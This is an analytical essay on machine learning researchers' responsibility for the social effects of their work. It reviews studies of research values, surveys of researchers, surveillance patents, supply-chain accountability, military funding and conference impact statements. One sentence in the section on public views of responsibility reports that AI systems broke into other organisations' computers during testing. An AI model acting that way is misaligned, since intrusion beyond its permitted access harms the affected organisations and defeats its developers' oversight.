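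The true share may be even lower than 12%. The classifier was right about 94% of its test sentences, but half of the sentences in the annotated collection came from a search that favoured words such as "fairness" and "privacy". Suppose that it misses 6% of the questions about society and wrongly flags 6% of the others. A reading of 12% then corresponds to a true share of

(0.12 − 0.06) / (0.94 − 0.06) ≈ 7%

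(Markus and colleagues also report that 26% of all sentences concern society. This is hard to square with their averages of 8% to 21% per paper for the different kinds of team, so the research questions are the safer measure.)

The papers they studied came from categories for AI, computer vision, language and computing's place in society, but not from the main category for machine learning. Their sample therefore probably underrepresents papers on general learning methods, which would make society look more prominent than it is in the field. Their results suggest that society gets about as little attention in ordinary papers as in admired ones.

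### Research values in 226,600 abstracts

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the search for merits beyond machine learning. They read 100 abstracts and settled on ten values, including performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, openness and implications for society. Two of them then labelled 1,032 sentences from 86 conferences and journals, and the team listed words and phrases that signal each value. They applied these lists to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022.

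Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling and rejected it because keyword searches and basic classifiers missed new values and favoured easily spotted ones. Jiang and colleagues got respectable results with automatic labelling, and their word lists did better than a large language model on at least five values. The two findings are compatible, since Jiang and colleagues automated only the labelling, after people had decided which values to look for.

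They scored each list with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged sentences that really express the value) and recall R (the share of such sentences that the list catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88. A list with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.64 would score 0.71 and miss more than a third of the sentences it should find. Scores for rare values are especially uncertain, because the test set had only about 310 sentences. If one sentence in 20 mentioned society, the score for that value would depend on about 15 sentences.

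The results support Birhane and colleagues' main point. Abstracts in computer vision and other AI subfields emphasise performance, generalizability and novelty, even outside the most cited papers. Jiang and colleagues also found that researchers in operating systems and computer architecture stress efficiency and performance, while those in computational biology, computer ethics and human-computer interaction mention openness more, and novelty and efficiency less. The preference for general and novel methods is therefore partly a custom of particular fields.

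Jiang and colleagues found that AI researchers became more likely to mention seven of the ten values between 2013 and 2022. They think authors learned to express their values more clearly, though the values themselves may have changed. They don't report what percentage of abstracts mentioned implications for society, so their study can't confirm or correct Birhane and colleagues' finding that 68% of papers didn't mention any. Authors are also unlikely to discuss harm in an abstract.

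### A value or a habit of writing

Jiang and colleagues observe that authors usually convey novelty through stock phrases such as "propose a technique". If these phrases are counted as evidence that authors value novelty, the count may partly measure how people learn to write abstracts. Similarly, machine learning researchers may leave out society because papers of this kind don't discuss it, just as a chemist who cares about world peace would leave it out of a paper on solvents.

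Birhane and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that, since authors write for reviewers and have little space, what they include shows what they believe the community values. On this reading, the study measures the community's standards, including its writing habits, rather than its members' personal convictions. The answer works well for the merits that authors mention but less well for omissions, because an author may leave something out without ever having considered it.

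The habit is not universal in AI. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) cites the conference Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence, where for more than three decades researchers have presented working systems with measurable benefits. It also describes how reviewers repeatedly rejected papers by a team of computer network researchers who had departed from the usual technical framing, until the team compromised on how they presented their work's effect on society. This is only one team's experience in a neighbouring field, but it shows how reviewers can sustain the habit among researchers who would prefer to break it.

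Kou and colleagues go further and argue that papers make social claims even when their authors leave them out. Funders, reviewers and the public expect machine learning research to be useful, so they will read a promise of benefit into a paper that makes none. Researchers who do "basic" work also have to respond to what companies and the US Department of Defense want to fund. The influence of funders is a good reason to doubt that basic research has no purpose behind it. But if silence counts as a social claim, it is hard to see how an author could avoid making one. The argument is more convincing for the papers, 17% by Birhane and colleagues' count, that mention a need in society but never explain how the work would meet it.

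### What researchers think they answer for

Asking researchers is one way to find out whether silence reflects indifference. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 responses. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects in the real world. This strong support surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, since people who develop a technology have often left responsibility to its users.

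O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents what one thing most worried them about AI, and the answers fit that older pattern better. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, while only 3% mentioned irresponsibility by developers or users. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research itself and leave its uses to everyone else.

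Both answers make sense if methods researchers don't think of themselves as creators of AI systems. Someone who proves that an optimiser converges can agree that the makers of a chatbot should be responsible for it. The survey question doesn't separate methods researchers from product developers, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how many methods researchers accept responsibility for what others do with a method.

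The sample may also over-represent people who already care about such questions. The response rate was 7.6%, and more than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", after the research rather than in planning it. It also found that researchers and the public differ on who should be responsible for safe use.

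Interviews suggest that developers also disagree with each other. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one participant described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with so many layers that responsibility becomes diffuse. Another argued that developers can't shift the blame onto their data.

The public seems to hold individual researchers less responsible than companies for what AI systems do. After reports in 2026 that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible. Most people (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. Respondents were judging a company's own tests, though, and might answer differently about a published method that strangers use.

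These surveys make it unlikely that most authors leave out social impact because they think it doesn't matter. Authors who care about the effects of AI may follow the purpose-neutral norm because they think those effects are someone else's job or expect reviewers to object to discussing them. A more direct test is to look at what authors write when a conference requires them to discuss social impact.

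### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Papers and surveys don't show where methods end up, but patents offer some evidence because they often cite the research behind an invention. Pratyusha Kalluri, Abeba Birhane, William Agnew and colleagues used such citations in "Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology", published in *Nature* in 2025. Kalluri, Birhane and Agnew had all worked on the study of values.

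Researchers collected more than 19,000 computer vision papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, and annotated by hand a random sample of 100 papers and patents. Nature Asia reports that 90% of the sampled papers and 86% of the sampled patents involved extracting data about people. Some dealt with faces and other body parts, others with people shopping or attending events, and others with the homes, streets and offices where people spend their time. In the larger collection, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country.

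The researchers annotated papers by hand partly because authors use "object" for anything a program can detect in an image, including a person, so a keyword search would miss many papers about people. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, says this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. It also makes it easier to write about identifying people without mentioning surveillance.

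The sample is small but adequate for its main result. Even with only 50 papers, the sampling error on a figure of 90% would be about eight percentage points either way. The fivefold rise is harder to interpret, because it is a rise in the number of papers that lead to surveillance patents rather than in their share of all papers. If a field publishes five times as many papers, five times as many will lead to surveillance patents even if researchers' interests haven't changed. Recent papers have also had less time to attract patents, which makes the rise look smaller.

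A larger uncertainty is what counts as surveillance. A program that detects when a nursing home resident has fallen extracts data about a person, and so does one that stops a driverless car from hitting a pedestrian. Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) reports only that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies", which leaves open how many people have used them that way. Companies also patent many inventions that they never build, and an applicant may cite a paper only as background.

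In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) compare two definitions of surveillance. Kirstie Ball and colleagues define it neutrally, as paying attention to a person or to factors associated with a person, which would cover both the nursing home and the car. Christian Fuchs reserves the word for gathering and using information in ways that involve "potential or actual harm", coercion or control. Garcia and Katirai prefer Fuchs's definition. But it may cover nearly as much as the neutral one, because it includes potential harm and a stalker could misuse almost any system that locates people. Neither definition shows how often computer vision research leads to harm, which would require a count of actual harm.

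Garcia and Katirai looked for ties to surveillance and the military among the sponsors of the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They left out universities, publishers and others with no stake in using the technology, and searched the websites of the remaining 469 companies and research institutes, along with news and public databases. They found documented ties for 44%, and about 30% of those sponsors did not disclose the connection publicly. This shows that many of the organisations paying for the conferences, and recruiting there, have a use in mind for this kind of work. But a large company counts if any part of its business has such ties, so the 44% did not necessarily all come to the conferences for military or surveillance purposes.

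Both studies therefore measure closeness to surveillance rather than surveillance itself. Garcia and Katirai explain that tracing a method to a particular product is often impossible without a whistleblower, because the data aren't public. The evidence still shows that analysing people is neither a rare nor an accidental use of computer vision research.

### What a study of optimisers would need

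Patent citations would reveal much less about an optimiser. Engineers usually get one from a software library, and someone applying for a patent on a camera system may write only that they trained a neural network. Researchers would have to search for the optimiser by name in code and papers as well as patents.

They would then have to separate people who used the optimiser from people who only mentioned it. *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing* (2026) addresses a similar problem by classifying why language-processing papers mention an algorithm. For patents, *Translation Readiness Index* (2026) notes that matched pairs of papers and patents are a tighter link than background citations. But such pairs would miss most uses of an optimiser, because the people who build a camera system with it rarely invented it.

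A raw count would also mislead. Suppose that 5% of all machine learning systems track people. An optimiser with 100,000 uses would then turn up in about 5,000 tracking systems, while a re-identification method with 1,000 uses, 95% of them for tracking, would turn up in only 950. To see which method has more to do with tracking, one can compare shares:

lift = (share of the method's uses that track people) / (share of all systems that track people)

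The re-identification method has a lift of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The optimiser has a lift of 1, so knowing that a system uses it does not change the probability that the system tracks people.

The optimiser could have had an effect even if its lift is 1. If it made training cheaper, some of those 5,000 tracking systems and some medical systems might not exist without it. Researchers would have to find out what each developer would have used instead, and whether the project would still have been affordable. They could compare similar companies that adopted the optimiser early and late, or ask developers which projects they had abandoned because training cost too much, since patent databases don't record those projects.

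## Abstraction and the division of responsibility

Computer science students learn early on to treat a program as a black box, describing only its inputs, its outputs and how the outputs depend on the inputs. Programmers call this abstraction. It lets people use a sorting routine without knowing how it works, and lets the routine's author write it without knowing whether people will use it to sort invoices or prisoners. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), who study how people make and use science and technology, argue that machine learning researchers have learned to ignore too much. If they are right, this habit would help explain why many researchers who care about the effects of AI leave those effects out of their papers.

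### A reformer inside AI

In "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997), Philip Agre recalls trying to reform AI as a PhD student at MIT in the 1980s. AI researchers relied on words, such as "planning", that had both an everyday meaning and a formal one. An influential book from 1960 defined a plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order of someone's actions, which covers almost anything people do. In their programs, researchers meant something much narrower, a list of steps the machine works out in advance and then carries out.

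Agre kept detailed notes on his own routines, such as washing dishes, and concluded that planning was the wrong way to describe them. When he said so, his colleagues thought he was denying that human behaviour has any order. Whatever alternative he described, they could call it "planning" in a broad sense.

They also told Agre that if his ideas were better, he should write a program that solved problems better than anyone else's. He thought this excluded the most important criticisms, because someone who thinks a field is working on the wrong problem can't show it by solving that problem faster. Agre had trouble with outside ideas himself, and at first he could read philosophy only as a specification for a machine.

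Agre and his fellow student David Chapman built an alternative called Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising instead of following a plan. He later realised that they had kept an assumption from the older programs. The program had a view of its whole world from above, as in a diagram, whereas a person at a sink sees only part of the kitchen.

Agre therefore gave up on replacing AI's ideas wholesale and proposed a "critical technical practice". Researchers would go on building systems, but when a system kept failing, they would use history, philosophy and sociology to check whether a mistaken idea was the cause. Mateas explains in *Reflective HCI Workshop* (2003) that such researchers question the foundations of their work to find new technical possibilities. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, writes that Agre saw AI as "mathematized philosophy", shaped by metaphors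 that could have been different had history gone another way.

Agre's colleagues had a point, because having to write a program that runs exposes vague ideas, and critics who never build anything may never find out that they were wrong. Neural networks later displaced much of the AI that Agre was criticising because they got better results, which is what his colleagues had asked for. But better results settle an argument only among people who accept that test. Kiri Wagstaff complained that researchers reported scores without asking what the scores meant outside machine learning, and a higher score would not have addressed her complaint.

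### Five traps at a bail hearing

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about researchers who try to design fair algorithms. These researchers usually pick a mathematical definition of fairness and build a model that satisfies it. Selbst and colleagues consider this a mistake because fairness is a property of a whole court system or hiring process, and the model is only one part of it.

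"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five "traps". Its main example is a judge's decision after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, set bail, or keep them in jail. In many places, a program estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date and gives the judge a score.

The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that the claim of fairness is about. Suppose that, among defendants who would come back to court, the program recommends jail for 20% in each of two groups. It is fair by that measure. But suppose that judges also jail a quarter of the people in the second group whom the program would have released. The share of that group who go to jail is then

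0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 40%

The program still passes its fairness test, because the test doesn't include the judge.

Researchers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the full meaning of a word like "fair". American regulators use a rule of thumb for hiring tests that a group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass, the ratio is 70%, which is suspicious. Whether the test is legal then depends on whether it relates to the job and whether the employer refused an equally effective test that would discriminate less. Researchers who turned the 80% rule into a definition of fairness kept the ratio and left out these questions. At a bail hearing, fairness may include the defendant's chance to dispute the data behind a risk score, which no error rate measures.

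The ripple effect trap is to assume that people will behave as they did before the program was introduced. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. Defendants may learn which answers count against them. The questionnaire for COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica investigated, asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and a defendant could easily guess which answer would lower the score. A county that adopts a program to release more people may use it to hold more people after the next election.

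The solutionism trap is that someone who starts with a program and improves it step by step may never ask whether the court needs one. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime without predicting anything.

Selbst and colleagues do not want researchers to give up abstraction. They accept that nobody can model every person and institution around a program, and suggest including at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the technical ones. Abstraction can also help critics. ProPublica found the racial gap in COMPAS's errors without knowing how the program calculated its scores.

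Their argument is strongest against papers that call a model "fair", because that is a claim about courts or employers, even if the researchers haven't studied any. A proof that an optimiser converges involves no such claim.

### When a method moves

The remaining trap, portability, bears most directly on methods research. Programmers admire reusable code, which fits the logic of domains, and machine learning makes reuse look easy. The tasks of predicting who will default on a loan, who will reoffend and who will be a bad employee are all "classification", so one algorithm seems to suit all three. Researchers have extended this approach to fairness, and Selbst and colleagues cite a well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" for any classifier.

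Suppose such a wrapper gives two groups the same rate of false positives. In a bail program, a positive is a prediction that the defendant will miss a court date, so a false positive may put someone in jail who would have turned up. Making that error equally common in both groups protects defendants. An employer then uses the same wrapper to screen job applications, where a positive is a prediction that the applicant will do the job well. Here a false positive is a weak applicant who gets an interview, which takes an hour of the employer's time. The error that hurts applicants is the false negative, which the wrapper does not equalise. The program could reject 20% of the good applicants in one group and 50% in the other and still count as fair. The employer could fix this by swapping the labels, but would first have to know why the wrapper's designer chose to equalise false positives.

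Moving a program from one court to another can be just as misleading. Suppose that in each of two counties, 30% of defendants with a certain score miss their court date. In the first county, most of those who miss it are avoiding trial. In the second, most have no car and live far from the court. Machine learning researchers have techniques for adapting a model to a new setting, but, as Selbst and colleagues point out, these treat the setting only as a change in the statistics that link inputs to labels. If those statistics are the same in both counties, the techniques would leave the model unchanged, and judges in the second county would jail people for lack of transport who could have got to court with a free ride.

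Selbst and colleagues compare this with a case that the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. Engineers in France developed generators and light bulbs for a development project in West Africa without considering how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity. The equipment failed when it arrived. Akrich concluded that designers write a "script" for how people will use an object, and that the script works only where the other people and things it relies on are in place.

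These examples are good reasons to check a trained model, or a claim of fairness, in a new place before using it there. They are weaker reasons against moving an algorithm, because gradient descent performs the same calculation in both counties, and only the data and what people do with the result differ. Portability also lets a small county use well-tested code that it could never have written, and when someone fixes a fault in shared code, every user can get the fix.

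### Always someone else's module

Programmers also use abstraction to divide up work. Since the 1970s they have split large programs into modules, each of which hides its details from people working on the others. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI to find out how this division affects their sense of responsibility. The participants, all but one of them men, included employees of eight companies, from startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and contributors to open-source projects.

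They pictured their work as a supply chain, with general research upstream and finished products downstream. In their view, the further downstream a piece of software is, the fewer possible uses it has and the more control the people working on it have over its effects.

A university researcher at the upstream end had developed a general procedure for optimising models. He called its possible applications "potentially endless", and could think of no worrying use beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. One participant compared his work to making a machine that makes pipe. He said he didn't know how he could stop the harm if somebody used the pipe for gun barrels, because he hadn't made the gun.

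An engineer in the middle combined existing components into machine translation demonstrations. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was open source. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias and believed the "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service.

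Further downstream, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He worried more about Facebook, which supplied the headsets the company's product ran on and which he did not trust.

Widder and Nafus say that the translation engineer seemed to be stating facts rather than making excuses. Participants could see harm when they stepped out of their role as engineers. One worked on a general-purpose framework, and when people asked whether his work was getting others killed by drones, he felt he could not deny it.

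Some participants did act. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into face recognition (whose face is it?). Another participant looked through videos that a client had sent for an "object tracking" project and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. The system would have recorded when they took breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client went away. The first case matters more for methods research because the upstream team could still make misuse harder, though not impossible.

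We can't infer how common these attitudes are from interviews with 27 people, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts. But later work on AI supply chains describes the same pattern. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) refers to a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each organisation can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains and outsourcing among 20 themes in AI unaccountability.

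A little arithmetic shows how this can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose that a system has five modules in a row, that each is right 95% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that any error spoils the result. The whole system is right

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of the time. All five developers can truthfully report 95%, and nobody is responsible for the 77% unless somebody tests the modules together.

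This is also a good argument for concentrating review on deployment, since only the organisation that assembles the system can run that test, and it knows who the users are. Specialists who know a hospital or a court will judge the risks there better than an algorithm's designer. Modules can also make software safer, although Widder and Nafus describe the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that modular programs needed fewer repairs and were easier to fix, while others found errors where many small modules met.

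However, an organisation reviewing a system at deployment may not know about risks that others built in. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep information to themselves, they may not know that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when components interact. The paper would keep the main responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, but give suppliers a share that depends on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a researcher who publishes a general method would usually have a small share, but a larger one if they knew of a danger and left it out of their paper.

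### "Blue sky" research for the military

Researchers can also distance themselves from how their work is used by calling it basic, meaning that they seek knowledge without a particular application in mind. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, tested this description against 7,187 documents in which the US Department of Defense, a major funder, invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search the documents, sort them by theme and match calls that the department reissued from year to year, and then read a selection closely.

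General and military aims often appear in the same funding call. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" and defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind. It also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and includes the suggestion that research on the brain could help integrate "warfighters" with AI agents. Another call, for historically Black colleges, invites research on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and lists artillery targeting as a possible use.

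Widder and colleagues also identify a recurring pattern they call "one small problem", in which funders praise a method and then ask researchers to remove whatever stops it from working in realistic conditions. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder credited reinforcement learning with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Researchers who solve such a problem both improve a general method and remove an obstacle to military use, but they need to mention only the improvement to the method in their paper.

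Universities draw similar lines. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the department, has distinguished weapons research from other military research. It did not count Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, as weapons research because the university had not put any weapons on it, which treats the vehicle as separate from any weapons that others might add.

These documents are good evidence of what the department wanted, but much weaker evidence about the researchers it funded. Widder and colleagues did not study the grants that followed, and they describe their reading of the documents as indicative rather than comprehensive. They argue that applicants learn to think like the department in order to win grants, but an applicant might equally add a paragraph about national security to a project that would have gone ahead anyway. Academics also influence the department,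 as Widder and colleagues recognise. Techniques appeared in the calls soon after they became popular among academics. Measuring the effect on grantees would require comparing their papers before and after a grant, or comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed one.

Agre's career shows that a funder can leave researchers free to follow their own interests and still benefit from what they find, which complicates the division of responsibility. For five years a foundation that supported military research paid for his studies, and it knowingly funded several students who opposed militarism. With that money and later a military grant, he spent months reading philosophy and literary theory. His work on Pengi then became popular, partly, he thought, because the military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots.

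### Two laboratories on one corridor

The line between basic and applied work is less stable than funders or researchers suggest. *Thinking science with thinking machines* (Hoffman, 2015) reports on observations of two AI laboratories in the same department of an American university between 2004 and 2007, including more than 200 meetings and other events. Hoffman describes how people kept basic and applied work apart ("partitioning"), flipped them, or collapsed the distinction.

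Members of one laboratory, the Deep Reasoning Group, mostly saw themselves as doing basic science, although most of their money came from federal agencies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. One member, Donald, had left a company because he thought its work was "AI-lite". He joined a DARPA project on planning for the Air Force, which he considered basic research, but DARPA stopped funding it because its reviewers thought it was too applied. Charles, one of the heads of the nearby Clever Minds Lab, believed that academic AI became "hallucinatory" when researchers lost touch with real use.

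Derek, who ran the first group, told his team not to write code just to impress DARPA at a demonstration. To test one program, he kept unseen questions from a mechanical aptitude exam in a drawer, so that nobody could build in the answers. The program got 70% of them right, but only when people who already knew its drawing interface well entered the questions. Hoffman remarks that the result may have depended on how well using the interface had trained these people, a possibility nobody at the laboratory discussed. This resembles the framing trap, with the user in the place of the judge.

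The group was less happy with a program to teach middle-school pupils about cause and effect. Derek partly blamed conditions in what he called the "rattier schools", which he said had nothing to do with the laboratory's intellectual interests. A teacher at one of those schools might have said the conditions were the whole problem.

Partitioning had advantages. Derek treated pleasing the funder and doing research as separate activities, so he could insist on the sealed exam, which was good science. Hoffman also argues that the distinction wasn't mere propaganda, because it affected what people worked on and who got money. But Donald and DARPA put the same project in opposite categories, so calling a project basic can't settle whether its researchers share responsibility for what the Air Force does with it.

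### What a theorist could do

Many theorists will feel that these criticisms don't concern them. In *Undone Computer Science*, Hermans observes that the mathematical tradition in computing largely leaves out applications. She also observes that computer science has no agreed answer on whether researchers are responsible for harm from their research, because its traditions differ. Which of the critics' demands could someone who proves theorems about optimisers meet?

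Widder and Nafus describe three possible futures: documenting harms within the present system of modules, strengthening the connections between suppliers and customers, and rejecting modules in favour of building software with the people it will affect. The last is the most ambitious. In their example, a team developed a patient intake form with community health workers in North Carolina, meeting weekly for 19 months and then less often for another six, which makes over 80 meetings for one form. The developer of an optimiser could not work this way on every use of it. If it had 100,000 uses, spending even an hour on each would take about 50 working years.

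Selbst and colleagues ask designers of court software to study the court before they build anything, which is reasonable because they know which court they are building for. They ask less of researchers who work far from any application, who might simply state the limits of their results. Theorists can do this in their own language. Suppose that a theorem guarantees an average error of at most 5%, and that a group makes up a share q of the population. The error within that group could still be as high as

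0.05 / q

A method that errs on 5% of a population could err on 50% of a group that makes up 10% of it, if all the errors fall in that group. In one sentence of a paper on the method, the author could warn the designers of a bail program to check small groups separately, without knowing anything about bail.

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman want researchers with military funding to face up to their part in the military's plans. A theorist can at least name the funding programme and quote its stated aim, which takes a line or two and no guesswork about future uses. Whether to accept the money is a harder decision, but it has nothing to do with how abstract the theorem is. (Gururaja acknowledges some military funding for his own work, though not for this study.)

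Researchers who publish code as well as a proof have more choices to make. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers focus on how developers release AI systems to the public. Someone who releases an optimiser can document its default settings and known failures. The face-detection team could also leave out the parts that would help with recognition, but an optimiser has no equivalent parts to leave out, because the same update rule trains every kind of model.

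Beyond this, a theorist's speculation about courts or battlefields would add little to a review by people who know those settings, and requiring it might produce a lot of bad sociology. Critics who want more will have to change how the field trains people. Hermans notes that the main international curriculum for computer science degrees, revised in 2023, has 17 areas of knowledge, none of them about research methods or the philosophy of science.

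Agre's demand applies partly to reviewers, who would have to accept criticism of a method from someone with no better method to offer. Theorists may find this easier than most of their colleagues, because they already admire impossibility proofs. Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, changed the argument about COMPAS by proving that standards of fairness conflict, without building a rival tool.

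## Impact statements and ethics review at conferences

Researchers need conferences to publish their work, so a conference can make nearly everyone in a field answer a question that most would otherwise not address. In March 2018, a dozen computer scientists proposed using that power. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a reprint of their proposal, compares computing to a medical profession that writes about the benefits of its treatments and ignores the side effects.

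They wanted reviewers to require every paper and grant application to discuss its likely good and bad effects on society, with references. To keep the demand reasonable, they suggested starting with harms that the press had already covered widely. Conferences would still publish papers that seemed likely to do more harm than good, but universities would count a pattern of choosing harmful projects against candidates for jobs or tenure, as they already do with plagiarism. The proposal was stricter on grants because, they argued, taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for research that will probably hurt them.

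Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that the proposal only requires even-handedness. This is a good answer to grant applicants, who have to promise something, but a weaker one to researchers whose methods papers promise nothing. In Birhane and colleagues' sample of admired machine learning papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, so they contained no claims of social benefit that needed balancing.

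### An exemption for general methods

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its possible consequences for society, both good and bad. But authors could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen" (NeurIPS, quoted in Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*).

The next year's NeurIPS chairs replaced the section with a checklist. Authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. One item was whether the paper discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper or leave it out. Any discussion they included now counted towards the page limit, though everyone got an extra page.

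| Rule | What authors must provide | What the author of a general method can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | A section on good and bad consequences | Write "not applicable" |
| NeurIPS 2021 | A checklist answer; NeurIPS encourages a discussion of harms | Leave the discussion out |
| NeurIPS checklist in 2026 papers | A checklist answer with a reason | Answer "N/A" and explain why |
| ICML 2026 | A statement of broader impact | Copy two sentences that ICML supplies |

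Under the purpose-neutral norm, researchers who publish general methods already don't have to state a purpose, and under all four rules they can also avoid discussing consequences. Those who copy the ICML wording state that their paper aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Under the more explicit NeurIPS guidelines, researchers who improve image generators should mention deepfakes, but nobody has to point out that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train deepfake generators faster.

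This exemption makes sense for a warning that applies equally to every optimiser, because it gives readers no information about the one they are reading about, and repeating it in every paper would waste their time. But this reasoning doesn't cover every general method. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest that some methods help organisations with large computing budgets far more than those with small ones. Researchers who introduce such a method could say so in a sentence, and readers would learn something that isn't true of methods in general.

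Two papers from 2026 illustrate how authors use the exemption, though they can't show how common such answers are. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) study why neural networks often settle on simpler solutions than their loss function requires, and propose a way to measure how strongly a training procedure pushes them toward those solutions. They answered "N/A" to the question about social impact, explaining that their method could speed up the development of neural networks and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI", but that none of those risks is specific to the paper. This explanation is candid, and probably about right for a tool of this kind. However, the checklist has no option for work that authors think has the same impact as other research in the field, and the guidelines define "N/A" as meaning that the work has no social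 impact, which isn't what Rudoler and colleagues wrote.

The other paper, *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2026), is about predicting rare extremes in chaotic systems from limited data. Its introduction mentions the climate, rogue ocean waves and financial markets. Under social impact, Thiel and colleagues answered "N/A" and wrote, "There is no societal impact of the work performed." That sentence repeats the guidelines' definition of "N/A" almost word for word. The claim is hard to believe, since better forecasts of extreme events would be useful to many people.

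### What authors write when a conference asks

Rules like these could change what authors write, which papers a conference publishes, or what researchers choose to work on. Evidence is most plentiful on what authors write, because NeurIPS 2020 left a large public record.

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers the conference accepted. They treated anything longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185, or 10%, as opt-outs, including 45 of 74 doubtful cases. The figure would have been 7% if they had counted none of the doubtful cases and 11% if they had counted all of them.

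Researchers doing general work used the exemption most often. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, compared with 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social side of machine learning. Theory and optimisation accounted for 17% of the papers but about 43% of the opt-outs. Three quarters of the theorists still wrote a statement, although NeurIPS had told them they did not have to.

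The average impact statement was 169 words long, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest was 4,337 words, in the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. That statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and several of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. Length is only a rough guide to quality, since a good warning might take two lines.

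Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues, Nanayakkara's team found that 24% dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, 19% with privacy, 10% with the environment and 6% with jobs. Some authors mentioned no harm, and some wrote only about the effect on their own technical field.

Authors had little reason to put more effort into their impact statements. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed them for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020). More than 75% of respondents who had submitted a paper believed that the conference did not consider the statements, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. The great majority spent under two hours writing their statements, and nearly half spent less than one. However, 16% asked someone else for help, and some supporters of the rule said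 that thinking through the impact of their work had been the most valuable part.

Once NeurIPS stopped requiring an impact statement, most authors stopped writing one. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 32.9%. They read a dozen of the other papers and found no discussion in any of them. If a fifth of the other papers did contain one, a sample of twelve would still include none about 7% of the time. Even then, the true share would be about 46%, roughly half of the previous year's 90%.

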